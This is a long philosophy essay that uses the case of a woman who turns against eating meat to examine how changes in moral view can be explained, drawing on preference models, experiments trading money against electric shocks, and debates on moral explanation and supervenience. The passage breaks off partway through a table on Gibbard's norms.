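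Other patterns of choice fit no additive functions. If Ruth's values were additive, her choice between two dishes that cause the same suffering would not depend on how much suffering that is. But suppose she chooses the tastier of two chicken dishes when the hens lived outdoors, and the cheaper one when they lived in cages, because she thinks it is indecent to enjoy eating a bird that was caged. The value she gets from taste then depends on how the hen lived, so separate weights for taste, price and suffering cannot describe her choices.

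Dietrich and List also assume that preferences are continuous, which excludes anyone who lets one dimension settle every comparison and uses the others only to break ties. Ruth, who thinks that eating meat is wrong, may refuse to accept even slight suffering for the best meal in the world. If so, no ratio can describe her, however large, because the additive model would have her eat the meat if it tasted good enough. Her choices at a butcher's wouldn't reveal this, since a ratio of 50 would also lead her to refuse all the meat there.

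#### Salience is all or nothing

In this model a dimension is either salient or not, and a dimension that isn't salient has a weight of zero. Dietrich and List leave degrees of salience to later work. The original Ruth granted that the animals' suffering counted for something, and whether the model fits her depends on what that involved. If she granted it only when asked, suffering may have played no part in her choices, and it could have become salient last month. If it made her a little reluctant at every meal, it was salient all along, and the model can't represent an increase in its weight.

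A theorist could get round this by dividing suffering into several dimensions, such as pain at slaughter, confinement, and a sow's frustrated urge to build a nest. Ruth might always have cared about the slaughter and only recently begun to care about the confinement. If we treated suffering as a single dimension, her weight on it would seem to have risen gradually as one dimension after another became salient. This may be what happened, but a theorist who can add a dimension whenever he needs one loses some of the simplicity that made the theorem attractive.

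The value functions never change, and neither does the "weighing relation" that Dietrich and List use instead when they describe options by properties rather than dimensions. They illustrate the weighing relation with cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. A person ranks the combinations in a fixed order, with sweet and healthy first, then healthy only, then sweet only, then neither. She prefers a sweet, unhealthy cake to a healthy one that isn't sweet when only sweetness is salient, but prefers the healthy one when both properties are salient. Her choice reverses even though she would always have ranked health above sweetness if she had considered both.

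On this account, Ruth's −4 for the suffering in pork already existed while she was eating pork. Nothing she did at the time could have revealed it, because suffering had no influence on her choices. A critic might say the theorist inferred the −4 from her present behaviour and projected it into the past. The claim becomes testable if suffering repeatedly gains and loses salience. If Ruth stops thinking about it at her parents' table and starts again on the train home, it should count for exactly as much on the train as it did before the visit.

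#### Two readings of the axioms

Dietrich and List offer two interpretations of their axioms and don't choose between them. On one, psychologists could identify what is salient to a person without relying on her choices, for example by studying what she perceives, imagines or has a concept of. The axioms are then claims about how minds work that experiments could refute. Researchers might ask Ruth every week to write down whatever comes to mind at the meat counter. A change in the salience of the crates might explain why she stopped buying pork if they first appeared on her list shortly before she stopped, but not if they had been there for years.

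On the other interpretation, the axioms are rules for deciding which dimensions to call salient. Suppose a theorist thinks that Ruth cares only about taste and price, but she prefers one of two dishes that are alike in both. He concludes that he has left out a salient dimension, not that the first axiom is false. If she violates the second axiom, he concludes that he has divided the dimensions badly, and he may combine two of them into one. Calling suffering salient is then a way of summarising her choices. The summary can still be informative, since it may predict choices she hasn't made yet, but it can't have caused the choices it summarises.

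Even on the psychological interpretation, the model does not explain why suffering became salient. Dietrich and List call it "macroscopic" and leave the cause open, much as Bradley's conditioning formulas take a new desirability as given. It is also hard to establish that only salience changed, even in their own applications. One concerns drivers who switched from large cars to small ones. A large car might score 5 for convenience and 1 for efficiency, and a small car 3 and 4. The large car wins if only convenience is salient, and the small one wins by 7 to 6 if both are. Dietrich and List point out that everyone already knew large cars burned a lot of fuel. But fuel had become more expensive, and they only presume that preferences would have changed without the price rise. Many drivers had probably also learned more about how burning fuel affects the climate.

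They also apply their account to American voters, who divided mainly by income and class in 1960 and increasingly by race in 2000. Here they accept that the parties may have changed their positions too, and they mention that a clever politician can win votes by making another dimension salient. A dimension can therefore become salient because this benefits someone else, and Ruth would want to know whether that had happened to her.

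### Paying to spare someone pain

There are no agreed units for the taste of pork or the suffering of a pig, but money and electric shocks are easy to count. Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014) studied how people trade one against the other in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*. According to the University of Oxford's description of the experiment, everyone received shocks that the researchers had adjusted to be mildly painful for that person. A "decider" then sat alone at a computer and made 150 to 160 choices, such as whether to take 7 shocks for £10 or 10 shocks for £15. The decider always got the money. In half the choices the decider would also get the shocks, and in the other half an anonymous "receiver" would. At the end the researchers carried out one of the choices.

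According to the University of Oxford's summary, the study involved 80 pairs of adults, who gave up about twice as much money on average to spare a stranger a shock as to spare themselves one. Crockett and her colleagues call this preference hyperaltruistic. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018), in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, report that another research group found the same preference with a different task.

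They also set out the model that best described the choices. If the more harmful option brings Δm more money and Δs more shocks, its value compared with the other option is

V = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

The number κ, between 0 and 1, measures a person's harm aversion. Someone with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit, and someone with a κ close to 1 would give up a lot of money to avoid a single shock. This is the additive model again, with a weight of κ on shocks and 1 − κ on money, so Ruth's r corresponds to κ ÷ (1 − κ). If we measure money in pounds, someone with a κ of 0.3 values avoiding a shock at 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 43p. In the example above, the harmful option offers £5 more for 3 more shocks, and a person should take it unless her κ is above 0.625. Each person has one κ for shocks to herself and another for shocks to the receiver.

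The model also allows a person to choose inconsistently. The probability that she chooses the harmful option is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−βV)), where a larger β means she follows her weights more strictly. If V is 0.5 and β is 2, she chooses it about 73 per cent of the time. One odd choice therefore doesn't refute the model, but many choices that no value of κ could fit would refute it.

#### Changing the weight with a drug

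*Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (Crockett, Siegel and colleagues, 2015) tested whether drugs could change κ. In one study, 89 healthy volunteers took either 30 mg of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin in the brain, or a placebo. In the other, 86 volunteers took either 150 mg of levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, or a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew who had taken what. After the drug had time to take effect, each volunteer made 172 choices between money and shocks.

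The researchers added a number λ to the model so that losing money or getting extra shocks could count for more than an equal gain. The model then correctly predicted 84 per cent of the choices in the first study and 85 per cent in the second.

Citalopram made volunteers more averse to shocks, both for themselves and for the stranger. The average price of a shock to the volunteer was 35p on the placebo and 60p on citalopram. For a shock to the stranger, it was 44p on the placebo and 73p on citalopram. Over the whole task, volunteers on citalopram chose about 30 fewer shocks for themselves and 35 fewer for the stranger than volunteers on the placebo.

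Levodopa had a weaker and different effect. It didn't significantly change either kind of harm aversion on its own, but it narrowed the gap between them, so that volunteers no longer valued the stranger's pain significantly more than their own. They chose about ten more shocks for the receiver than the placebo group did. This result was only just significant (p = 0.040). A direct test of whether the two drugs affected the gap differently was not significant, so it is uncertain whether they did.

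Several checks count against other explanations of the citalopram result. The drug did not change λ or how strong a shock had to be before it hurt. Volunteers had to press a key to get the more harmful option in half the choices and to avoid it in the other half, so a drug that merely made people slower to press keys would not produce the same effect in both. Some volunteers on citalopram felt more feeble or troubled, but the effect remained just significant after allowing for this. The main limitation is that nobody did the task before taking the drug, so the researchers had to infer a change in weights by comparing one group with another.

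The volunteers on citalopram had received no more information about shocks, money or the stranger than those on the placebo, so a measured weight can change without a person being told anything new. Suppose someone secretly gave Ruth citalopram, and it raised her r by about two-thirds, as it did the price volunteers put on a stranger's shock. If her r had been 1.5, it would now be 2.5. This shift in her weights would make her refuse the pork dish she used to eat, even though she had learned nothing about pigs.

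#### Which side of the scales moved

Since κ is a rate of exchange between money and pain, a rise in κ is ambiguous in the same way as a rise in r. Choices alone don't show whether pain has come to matter more or money has come to matter less. As Yu and colleagues explain, people may be hyperaltruistic because a stranger's pain matters more to them than their own, or because money matters less to them when they get it by hurting someone.

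Yu and colleagues look for an answer in a later brain imaging study by Crockett's group. The more hyperaltruistic people were, the less their dorsal striatum, an area involved in valuing rewards, responded to money gained by shocking others compared with money gained by shocking themselves. The researchers found no area where hyperaltruism was related to the difference between responses to other people's pain and to one's own. This suggests that hyperaltruistic people valued money less when it came from hurting someone else. If so, Ruth may have given up bacon because she enjoys it less now that she thinks about where it came from, without coming to care more about pigs. But the evidence is a correlation across individuals, so it doesn't show that the weaker response caused the choices.

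Beliefs may also be involved. Crockett and colleagues suggest that people may spare strangers because they aren't sure how badly a shock hurts someone else and don't want to risk causing unbearable pain. Levodopa might then have reduced hyperaltruism by making people less uncertain about the stranger's pain. If so, the drug changed something closer to a factual belief than to a weight, though either change would appear in the model as a change in κ. Citalopram's effect on people's choices about their own shocks is harder to explain this way, because people had just felt those shocks.

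#### The same person in different situations

Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, gave 80 people a similar task with 240 choices. In half of these, people could accept more shocks to gain more money, and in the other half they could accept more shocks to lose less. κ was again higher for the other person's shocks than for the participant's own when there was money to gain, but this difference disappeared when there was money to lose.

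Zhang and colleagues also estimated people's sensitivity to money separately from their sensitivity to shocks. When people stood to gain money, both sensitivities depended on who would get the shocks. When they stood to lose money, only their sensitivity to money did. This change seems to have come from how people responded to pain, whereas the brain study had suggested that hyperaltruism came from how they responded to money. The two results concern different comparisons and may both be right, but they show that κ combines more than one thing.

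In a second study, 46 people did the task once after a nasal spray of the hormone oxytocin and once after a placebo spray. On oxytocin, they were hyperaltruistic even when they stood to lose money. They were also more likely to say they saw the task as harming others rather than helping them, and a statistical analysis linked this to their choices. The weights may therefore have changed because people saw the same choices differently, as Ruth may have come to see the crate differently. But people on oxytocin also chose the more painful option more often overall, so the spray wasn't simply a moral improvement.

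A person may have no single weight on other people's suffering if κ can change within an hour when gains are replaced with losses. PsyPost reports that participants in the 2014 study, who had given up money to spare strangers pain, were much more selfish when given the chance to donate to charity. Ruth may likewise have one ratio at the butcher's and a lower one when an animal sanctuary asks her for money. Someone who says her weight on suffering has risen should specify in which situations.

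These experiments measured what people chose, but Ruth's new view also covers what her neighbour eats. Yu and colleagues describe a task in which people chose between money and shocks, then judged someone else's choices. They blamed the other person more when a harmful choice caused more shocks, and less when it earned more money. Participants' own harm aversion affected how much the shocks and the profit influenced their blame. So the weights people use to choose seem related to those they use to judge. The citalopram study recorded only choices, but Crockett and colleagues cite earlier work in which altering people's serotonin also changed their answers to hypothetical moral questions. So a drug may be able to change what a person thinks is wrong as well as what she is willing to do.

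## When an explanation of moral change only restates it

If citalopram led Ruth to condemn meat, the drug would be part of the explanation of her new view. It is less clear that the greater weight she gives to suffering would also help explain it. Crockett and her colleagues inferred such weights from people's choices, so using the weights to explain those same choices may be circular. Philosophers usually illustrate this problem with Molière's joke about a would-be doctor who says opium causes sleep because it has the power to cause sleep.

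### The dormitive virtue

In a mock medical examination in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), the candidate has to say why opium makes people sleep. He answers in bad Latin that opium has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy. The doctors applaud and admit him to the profession.

Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* collects complaints about such answers from Molière's time to the present. Joseph Glanvill called the similar claim that fire burns because of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". John Locke thought that crediting digestion to a digestive faculty means only that something able to digest does the digesting. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Peirce on Dormitive Virtue* (2009), the American philosopher C. S. Peirce described the trick as a grammatical one, in which the candidate turns the predicate "puts people to sleep"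 into an abstract noun. We can do the same with Ruth by turning "she weighs suffering more" into "an increase in her weight on suffering".

Two of the complaints that Taylor describes form a dilemma. If opium's dormitive virtue is only the regular pattern of people falling asleep after taking it, it can't explain that pattern. If it is something that produces the pattern, nobody has said what it is. A pharmacologist can say more, for example that opium contains morphine, which resembles substances the body makes and binds to the same receptors in the brain. Similarly, the weight Ruth gives to suffering is either a pattern in her choices and judgements, which can't explain itself, or something in her that produces the pattern, which still has to be identified.

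Whether an answer is empty also depends on the question. Suppose Laura takes opium and falls asleep before Sarah, who took none. "Laura took opium, which has a dormitive virtue" is a reasonable answer to someone who asks why Laura fell asleep first. Taylor notes that most of the controversy is about the general question of why opium makes people sleep, where the answer looks much worse. Similarly, if Ruth's host asks why she left her ham on Tuesday, "She weighs suffering more than she used to" is a good answer, since he may have thought she was ill. If he asks why she has turned against meat, the same answer may only restate the change he is asking about, because giving suffering more weight against taste is a large part of turning against meat.

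### Desires that follow from the action

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel made a similar complaint about explaining actions by desires. He distinguished desires that simply come over a person, such as hunger, from desires that she reaches by thinking, such as wanting to go shopping because the fridge is empty.

Suppose Ruth doesn't buy bacon because she believes this will spare pigs some suffering. We can then say that she wants to spare pigs suffering without finding out anything more about her, because anyone who acts for that reason counts as having that desire. In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden quotes Nagel as writing that the desire "simply follows from the fact" that such considerations motivate the person. Nagel concluded that the desire is a logically necessary condition of her action but need not be one of its causes. If so, mentioning her desire adds nothing to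 the explanation that she thought not buying bacon would spare pigs suffering, and we still don't know why that thought began to motivate her.

Philippa Foot and John McDowell both accepted Nagel's argument, but Pigden thinks it is a bad one. If a man is a son, it follows that he has or had parents, yet his parents were among the causes of his existence. A logical connection between two descriptions doesn't show that the things they describe have no causal connection. So even if Ruth's wish to spare pigs follows from what she did and why, the wish may have helped cause her to do it.

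Pigden also doubts that the desire follows at all. On his view, a desire is whatever underlies a range of dispositions. If Ruth wants to spare pigs, she will tend to take other steps that she thinks will spare them, such as checking whether the pastry contains lard, and to remove obstacles in her way. It would be very odd, but not contradictory, for someone to leave the bacon because she thought this would spare pigs and yet have no tendency to do anything else for them.

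If Pigden is right about what desires are, Nagel's complaint applies only to some explanations. When a friend says that Ruth wanted to spare pigs, and the only evidence is that she left the bacon for that reason, the friend has told us nothing new. But if the friend has also seen her put back the pastry, there is evidence of something that could explain both actions.

A preference that an economist defines by choices explains less than a desire does. It only summarizes what Ruth picks, so it can help us predict her choices but can't explain them. Similarly, a farmer can use last year's rainfall records to predict rain, although the records don't cause it.

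### What naming a disposition can explain

Gilbert Ryle (1949) thought people often want this sort of summary when they ask for an explanation. In *The Concept of Mind*, he compared two answers to the question of why a glass broke, that a stone hit it and that it was brittle. The second answer places the breakage in a pattern rather than naming another event before it, because a brittle glass is one that would shatter if anything hard struck it.

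Ryle thought that motives are dispositions, like brittleness. On his view, saying that a man boasted to a stranger out of vanity means that he generally does what he thinks will win admiration, and that this boast was an instance. Ryle called such statements "inference tickets" because they entitle us to infer what the man will do on other occasions. Alvarez, in *Ryle on motives and dispositions*, quotes Ryle's view that many of our main concepts for describing human behaviour are dispositional.

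Ryle's account supports what Ruth's host heard about the ham. He can now group Tuesday's refusal with others and stop wondering whether she has a stomach ache. But the account doesn't explain why Ruth's new pattern of refusals began. Similarly, if a glass that used to bounce now shatters, "it has become brittle" classifies the change, but we would still want to know what made it brittle, such as being left in the freezer.

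David Lewis offers a different defence in *Causal Explanation*. He holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, which is all the events that led up to it and how they depended on one another. A car crash may depend on an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver and the upbringing that made the driver reckless. Nobody could list all the causes, so every explanation is partial, though some are more partial than others. An explanation need not even name a cause. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when a foreign leader dropped dead, "just coincidence" is informative because it means there was no plot.

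Lewis applies this to the opium. Suppose the merchants know that opium does nothing, and whenever a customer takes some, they sneak in and give him a real sleeping drug. A doctor who cites a dormitive virtue implies that this story is false, because he implies that something in the opium itself caused the sleep. He also implies that the patient didn't just happen to be tired. So his explanation is poor, but it still gives some information.

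By this standard, hardly any explanation of Ruth's change is empty. "Something in her changed" rules out the explanation that the butcher closed. Lewis accepts that explanatory information can be true but of little use, either because there is too little of it or because it is what he calls "stale news", which the listener already had. Nobody suspected the opium merchants, and nobody who has heard Ruth condemn meat thinks the butcher's closing explains her change. A useful explanation has to rule out something a listener might reasonably have believed.

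### Four tests

These arguments suggest four questions to ask about any supposed explanation of a change of moral view:

1. Is there evidence for the cause apart from the change that it is meant to explain?
2. Can we use it to predict other judgements?
3. Does it exclude a live rival, meaning another explanation that someone has reason to take seriously?
4. If somebody altered the supposed cause, would the judgement alter too?

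Someone who follows Ryle would care most about the question of prediction, and someone who follows Lewis would care most about the question of rival explanations. Independent evidence answers the objection that an explanation is circular. Asking whether altering the supposed cause would alter the moral change helps distinguish causes from things that merely accompany the change. For example, a falling barometer helps people predict a storm, but holding up the needle would not prevent it.

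An explanation that fails all four tests only restates the change. One that passes some of them may still be shallow, since we can ask what produced the cause it gives.

#### "She weighs suffering more"

We have independent evidence for this only if we learned about the weight Ruth gives to others' pain from something other than her condemning meat. Suppose she had taken part in a study with money and electric shocks in the spring and again in the summer, and the price she put on a stranger's pain had doubled. If she then turned against meat in the autumn, we would have evidence of an earlier change that didn't depend on her views about meat.

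Saying that Ruth now gives suffering more weight helps predict her other choices, as long as she gives it the same weight in different situations. If she refuses the feast, we would expect her to refuse the pork dish too, and to pay more for eggs from hens that live outdoors. If she doesn't, the explanation was too general, and perhaps only her view of pigs has changed.

The explanation that she now gives more weight to suffering mostly rules out other changes in how she values things. For example, she may have lost interest in food, or decided that pigs need more room than she used to think. These are real possibilities, and her other choices can help rule them out. But the explanation is compatible with nearly every account of what caused the change. Either an evening of reasoning or a pill might have increased the weight she gives to suffering.

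The citalopram study doesn't settle whether a weight has effects of its own. The drug changed both people's weights and their choices, but the experimenters calculated the weights from the choices, so the two changes had to match. The study is good evidence that the drug caused both, and the weight is a convenient measure of what the drug did. To test whether the weight itself has effects, an experimenter could raise it by several unrelated methods, measure it from choices about shocks, and see whether people's views about meat changed with it each time.

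Even then, the weight might not be a single thing. Lewis describes two people who are immune to smallpox, one because he has antibodies and the other because he has dormant antibody-makers. They share the property of having something or other that protects them. Lewis argues that this shared property doesn't cause anything, because the antibodies protect one man and the antibody-makers protect the other. Ruth and a friend might likewise have the same weight on suffering, Ruth because she pities animals and her friend because he believes in a principle. If we learned this, we could make a prediction that we couldn't make from the weight alone. A good argument against the principle should change the friend's choices and leave Ruth's much as they were.

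#### "She came to feel for animals"

If feeling for animals includes thinking that people shouldn't treat them badly, then it includes much of Ruth's new view, and we have no independent evidence of it. The sentence is a better explanation if it refers to pity, which she could have felt while still thinking that meat was permissible. She might have written in her diary in May that a lorry full of pigs upset her, and gone on eating bacon until July. Her pulse might have risen when she saw the lorry. It matters whether the feeling came first, because a new moral judgement can also produce a feeling.

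Explaining Ruth's view by pity also leads to some different predictions than explaining it by the weight she gives to suffering in general. Faces and large eyes evoke pity. If pity explains her view, we should expect her to condemn eating lambs sooner than eating mackerel, even if she thinks mackerel suffer just as much. If she condemns both equally, then either pity wasn't the cause, or pity first changed her view and she then extended it to fish by reasoning.

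Her brother may suspect that she only wants to please her vegetarian friends. That could explain the change, but the May entry counts against it if she hadn't met them by then. The entry would count less against the idea that she reasoned her way from dogs to pigs, since she might have done that in April and pitied the pigs as a result.

An experimenter could test whether changing the feeling changes the judgement by increasing pity for animals in some people, chosen at random, and not in others. This would have to be done without teaching them anything about animals, which rules out sending them to a farm. The experiments with disgust don't settle the question because they used disgust from sources unrelated to what people were judging, whereas pity for pigs is related to eating them.

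A negative result could also mislead him. Suppose he dulls Ruth's pity in September and she still condemns eating meat. Her pity may still have caused her view in July, by making her think about facts that she now accepts as reasons. He would have had to dull her pity before July to find out whether it started her view.

#### "She came to see that it is wrong"

"Ruth came to see that eating meat is wrong" implies that eating meat is wrong, just as "Ruth saw that the pan was hot" implies that the pan was hot. Without that implication, the sentence means only that she came to think eating meat is wrong, which is the change we wanted to explain. The sentence therefore only restates the change unless the wrongness of eating meat helps to explain why Ruth believes it is wrong.

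There may be evidence, apart from Ruth's change, that eating meat is wrong. She can argue from the case of the dog, and her argument would be just as good if someone else had made it. But such an argument doesn't show that the wrongness influenced her. We can also make predictions from the sentence. If Ruth can now see what is wrong with the crates, she should object to hens in cages but not to a farm where the animals live well and nobody kills them. We would predict the same things if she were responding only to the animals' suffering and death, so these predictions don't favour an explanation that mentions wrongness.

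Saying that Ruth saw that eating meat was wrong does rule out other explanations, such as that she came to condemn it merely because of her friends or a stomach bug. But anyone who suspects one of those explanations will also doubt that she saw it was wrong.

The hardest test for this sentence is whether changing the wrongness of eating meat would change Ruth's judgement. Nobody can make eating meat permissible while leaving the farms as they are, so we can only ask what she would have thought if it hadn't been wrong. Two philosophers gave opposite answers to a similar question.

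### Harman's cat and the proton

Gilbert Harman asks in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of *The Nature of Morality* (1977), whether people can test moral beliefs by observation, as scientists test theories. His first example is a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." We have to mention the physicist's training to explain this thought, but it is also reasonable to suppose that a proton passing through the chamber caused the trail. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton.

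Someone comes round a corner, sees a group of children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and immediately thinks that this is wrong. We can explain her thought by supposing that the children really are burning a cat, that she sees them do it, and that she has a certain moral sensibility. We don't seem to need the further assumption that burning the cat really is wrong, which Harman calls "totally irrelevant" to explaining her judgement. Given what she saw and how her parents brought her up, she would have made the same judgement whether or not there are any moral facts.

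Harman considers two objections to this. The first is that the children might burn the cat because doing so is wrong, so its wrongness would help explain what the witness sees. He answers that their belief that it is wrong would explain what they do, and that they could have this belief even if it were false. The second is that morality might be like mathematics. Nobody sees the number twelve, but physicists need mathematics to explain what they do see, which gives indirect evidence for it. Harman thinks that moral principles don't help explain what we see even in this indirect way.

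If Harman is right, "she came to see that it is wrong" explains nothing about Ruth beyond what "she came to respond to the animals' suffering" explains. It wouldn't follow that eating meat is permissible. In his next chapter, Harman admits that we can have evidence for a claim even if it never explains an observation. Claims about the average American don't explain why any particular American behaves as he does, but we can find evidence for them by studying particular Americans.

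### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon answered with a test for whether an assumption is relevant to an explanation (quoted in notes for an ethics course, MIT OpenCourseWare, 2009). Roughly, if an assumption is completely irrelevant to explaining a fact, the fact would have been the same even if the assumption had been false. Sturgeon grants for the sake of argument that there are moral facts, then asks what would have happened if they had been different. If Hitler hadn't been morally depraved, he wouldn't have ordered the extermination of millions of people, so his depravity is relevant to explaining why he ordered it.

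Sturgeon says the same about the cat, as Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022) explains. If what the children did had not been wrong, it would not have been gratuitous cruelty. They might have been cremating a cat that was already dead, for example. The witness would then have seen something different and would not have thought it wrong, so her judgement does depend on the wrongness.

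A follower of Harman will object that Sturgeon has changed what the children do. We were supposed to keep the living cat, the petrol and the cruelty, and imagine only that none of it was wrong, in which case the witness would still have condemned it. According to Peped's *Summary*, Sturgeon accepts this but says the same is true of the physicist. If we keep the vapour trail and the physicist's training, but imagine that physics is so badly mistaken that such trails have nothing to do with protons, he would still have thought, "There goes a proton." So protons and moral facts both fail the test if we keep everything else the same, and both pass if we let the surrounding facts change with them.

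This is a good reply to the claim that ethics has a special problem, but a weaker argument that wrongness explains anything, because the test is too easy to pass. If the barometer hadn't fallen, the air pressure would have been higher and there would have been no storm, but the barometer didn't cause the storm. Similarly, the cat's suffering may make the act wrong and also make the witness disapprove of it. If the act hadn't been wrong, there would have been no suffering and no disapproval, even if the wrongness had no effect on anyone. Majors (2007) surveys this debate in *Moral explanation*, including the limits of Sturgeon's test, and argues that explanations can't do without moral properties.

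Sturgeon can answer that the wrongness of burning the cat consists in its cruelty. If so, whatever the cruelty causes, the wrongness causes too. This answer depends on a theory of what wrongness is, and Harman's argument was supposed to make us doubt that we need one.

#### Why now?

Ruth's case raises a difficulty that the cat case doesn't. The witness judges as soon as she sees the flames, whereas Ruth knew about the crates for years and thought eating meat was fine. Lewis illustrates contrastive questions with his visit to Melbourne. He went there rather than to Oxford or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for good friends and plenty of trains was also a cause, but it would still have been one if he had gone to Wellington, so it doesn't explain why he went to Melbourne instead. Likewise, if eating meat is wrong, it was just as wrong last year, so its wrongness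 can't explain why Ruth changed her mind this year rather than last.

Sturgeon's most interesting example avoids this difficulty. Slavery is very old, but widespread moral opposition to it arose only in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and North America. A common explanation is that slavery in the British and French colonies and the United States was much worse than earlier kinds. If this is correct, opposition grew as slavery became a greater wrong. A follower of Harman would say that the brutality alone explains the opposition. Ruth's case is different because she doesn't believe that farms have got worse.

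Someone who thinks that Ruth saw a moral truth therefore has to add what had kept her from seeing it earlier. A walker sees a mountain because it is there, but she sees it at noon because the mist has cleared. Ruth's obstacle might have been her daily bacon, which gave her a reason not to consider whether eating meat was wrong. This is a better explanation than "she came to see that it is wrong", and we can test it. If it is right, other people who stop eating meat for an unrelated reason, such as a doctor's orders, should become more likely to condemn eating it. That result wouldn't show that there was a moral truth to see, though, because someone who thinks that Ruth merely lost a motive for approving of meat would predict it too.

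### Explaining a view and justifying it

Harman points out that "observation" can mean either what the witness observed, that burning the cat is wrong, or her thinking so. A principle about unnecessary suffering might explain why burning the cat is wrong without explaining why she thinks it is. The questions "Why is eating meat wrong, Ruth?" and "Why does Ruth think that eating meat is wrong?" differ in the same way, but people often ask either one by saying "Why do you think that?"

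If Ruth's neighbour asks her over his roast why she changed her mind, "Because my weights shifted" would be a strange reply. It may be true, and a psychologist might find it useful, but it gives neither of them a reason not to eat the roast. "Because the sow can't turn round" is a reason, whether or not it is a sufficient one. But it doesn't explain why she changed her mind when she did, because the sow couldn't turn round last year either.

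The philosopher Boswell describes Dave, who kneels because of unconscious beliefs and drives. An analyst might be able to explain why Dave kneels, but Dave himself cannot. Ruth would be in the same position if a change in her brain chemistry made her give more weight to suffering and she could offer no reason for doing so. Her moral view would have a good causal explanation, but to her it would seem like something that had happened to her.

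The same distinction makes Nagel's argument more plausible than Pigden allows, but only as a claim about reasons. When Ruth leaves the bacon, she is thinking about pigs, not about her desire to help them, and mentioning that desire wouldn't give her a better reason. McDowell made a similar point about people who act for the sake of their own future. But her desire can be one of the causes of her action without being one of her reasons, and Pigden's objection is about causes.

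Learning what caused a view can still affect whether a person should keep it. Suppose Ruth learns that someone has been putting citalopram in her coffee, and that the drug would have turned her against meat even if the pigs had lived in a wood. Her change of view is then no evidence about the pigs, and she should reconsider the question. She would find that the sow still can't turn round, and that the weight she used to give suffering also had causes, including twenty years of Sunday roasts. So learning about the drug doesn't give her a reason to return to that weight unless the roasts were a more reliable influence on her judgment than the drug.

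## What counts as moral learning on rival theories of ethics

Suppose Ruth turned against meat after thinking hard about pigs, not because someone drugged her coffee. Whether she learned a moral truth depends on whether moral truths exist and what they are like. According to one argument, someone as well informed as Ruth can't have learned one, because she had nothing left to find out.

### The puzzle about supervenience

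Philosophers often represent what a person knows by the set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, that she hasn't ruled out. Yalcin (2016) explains in *Expressivism by force* that gaining information, on this model, means ruling out more of these worlds. When Ruth hears that it is raining, she rules out the worlds in which it is dry.

Most philosophers also think that the moral facts supervene on the other facts, meaning that two worlds can't differ morally unless they differ in some other way too. If it is wrong to keep a sow in a crate, it is wrong to keep an exactly similar sow in exactly similar circumstances. Hattiangadi (2018), in *Moral supervenience*, puts the idea in a formula:

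□(NT ⊃ M)

Here N describes all the non-moral facts, T adds that nothing exists beyond what N requires, and M is any moral truth, such as that suffering is bad in itself. The box means "necessarily", so the formula means that N and T together guarantee M. The puzzle then runs as follows:

1. A person learns something only if she rules out a way the world might have been.
2. Someone who knows every non-moral fact has ruled out every world but one.
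3. By supervenience, no other world has the same non-moral facts and different moral ones.
4. So she can't learn a moral truth.

Ruth doesn't know every non-moral fact, but suppose she knows all those that bear on whether eating meat is wrong. It is then wrong either in every world she leaves open or in none of them. If it is wrong in all of them, the model implies that she already had that information while she was frying bacon. If it is wrong in none, then it isn't wrong, so she can't learn that it is.

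There must be a mistake here, because people who agree on every non-moral fact about farms can still wonder whether farming pigs is wrong. Hattiangadi argues that we can conceive of a particular moral truth failing to hold while all the non-moral facts stay the same. If whatever we can conceive is possible, then supervenience is false and Ruth did have a possibility to rule out. But most cognitivists would rather keep supervenience and deny that whatever we can conceive is possible.

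### Necessary truths and new concepts

A pupil who thinks that 391 is a prime number divides it by 17 and gets exactly 23. She has learned something, even though she hasn't ruled out any possible world, because there is none in which 391 is prime. If moral truths are necessary in the same way, Ruth could have learned one by reasoning from what she already knew.

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, allow for this by counting possibilities differently. We don't generally know which moral theory is correct, so for all we can tell, several sets of moral facts might go with the same non-moral facts. Ruth rules out an epistemic possibility, meaning something that might be so for all she knows, even if it could never really have been so.

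The comparison with arithmetic is less helpful when we ask how Ruth found out. The pupil can multiply 17 by 23, and anyone who knows arithmetic will get the same result. Ruth can check that her view of pigs follows from her view of dogs, but her view of dogs is a moral view too. If she keeps giving reasons, she will eventually reach a moral claim she didn't derive from anything else. Mathematicians also start from axioms they can't prove, but they disagree about those axioms much less than people disagree about whether eating meat is wrong.

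Another answer uses Mary, the scientist who had never seen red. Some philosophers think that a person who knew every non-moral fact but had no moral concepts would be missing something, as Mary was, and conclude that moral facts are additional to all the others. Yetter Chappell (2013), in *Mind-Body Meets Metaethics*, proposed the Moral Concept Strategy to resist this conclusion. It copies the physicalist reply that Mary gains a new concept of red experience when she first sees something red, but uses it to think about a brain state she had already read about. Similarly, someone who knows that an act causes needless suffering might later come to think of that same feature as the act's wrongness, and so grasp an old fact in a new way.

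The original Ruth already had the concept of wrongness, since she applied it to people who kicked dogs. She would therefore have gained a new thought composed of old concepts. People often learn that two concepts apply to one thing, but they usually need evidence. For example, a man who has read about a masked burglar learns that the burglar is his neighbour when he finds the mask in his neighbour's shed. The mask rules out worlds in which the burglar is somebody else. Ruth found no such evidence, so a cognitivist who uses the Moral Concept Strategy still has to explain what entitled her to connect the two concepts.

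### Gibbard's worlds and norms

Allan Gibbard kept the idea that a person who adopts a new moral view rules something out, but he did not suppose that there are moral facts to discover. He represented a state of mind as a set of pairs, each made up of a possible world and a complete system of norms that classifies every possible act as forbidden, optional or required. To think that eating meat is wrong is to rule out every pair whose norms permit it, given the facts of that world.

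Suppose there are only two kinds of world and two systems of norms. The systems agree about everything except whether a person may cause an animal severe suffering for a small pleasure. Each cell gives the resulting verdict on eating meat:

| | Norms that forbid it | Norms that permit it |
|---|---|---|
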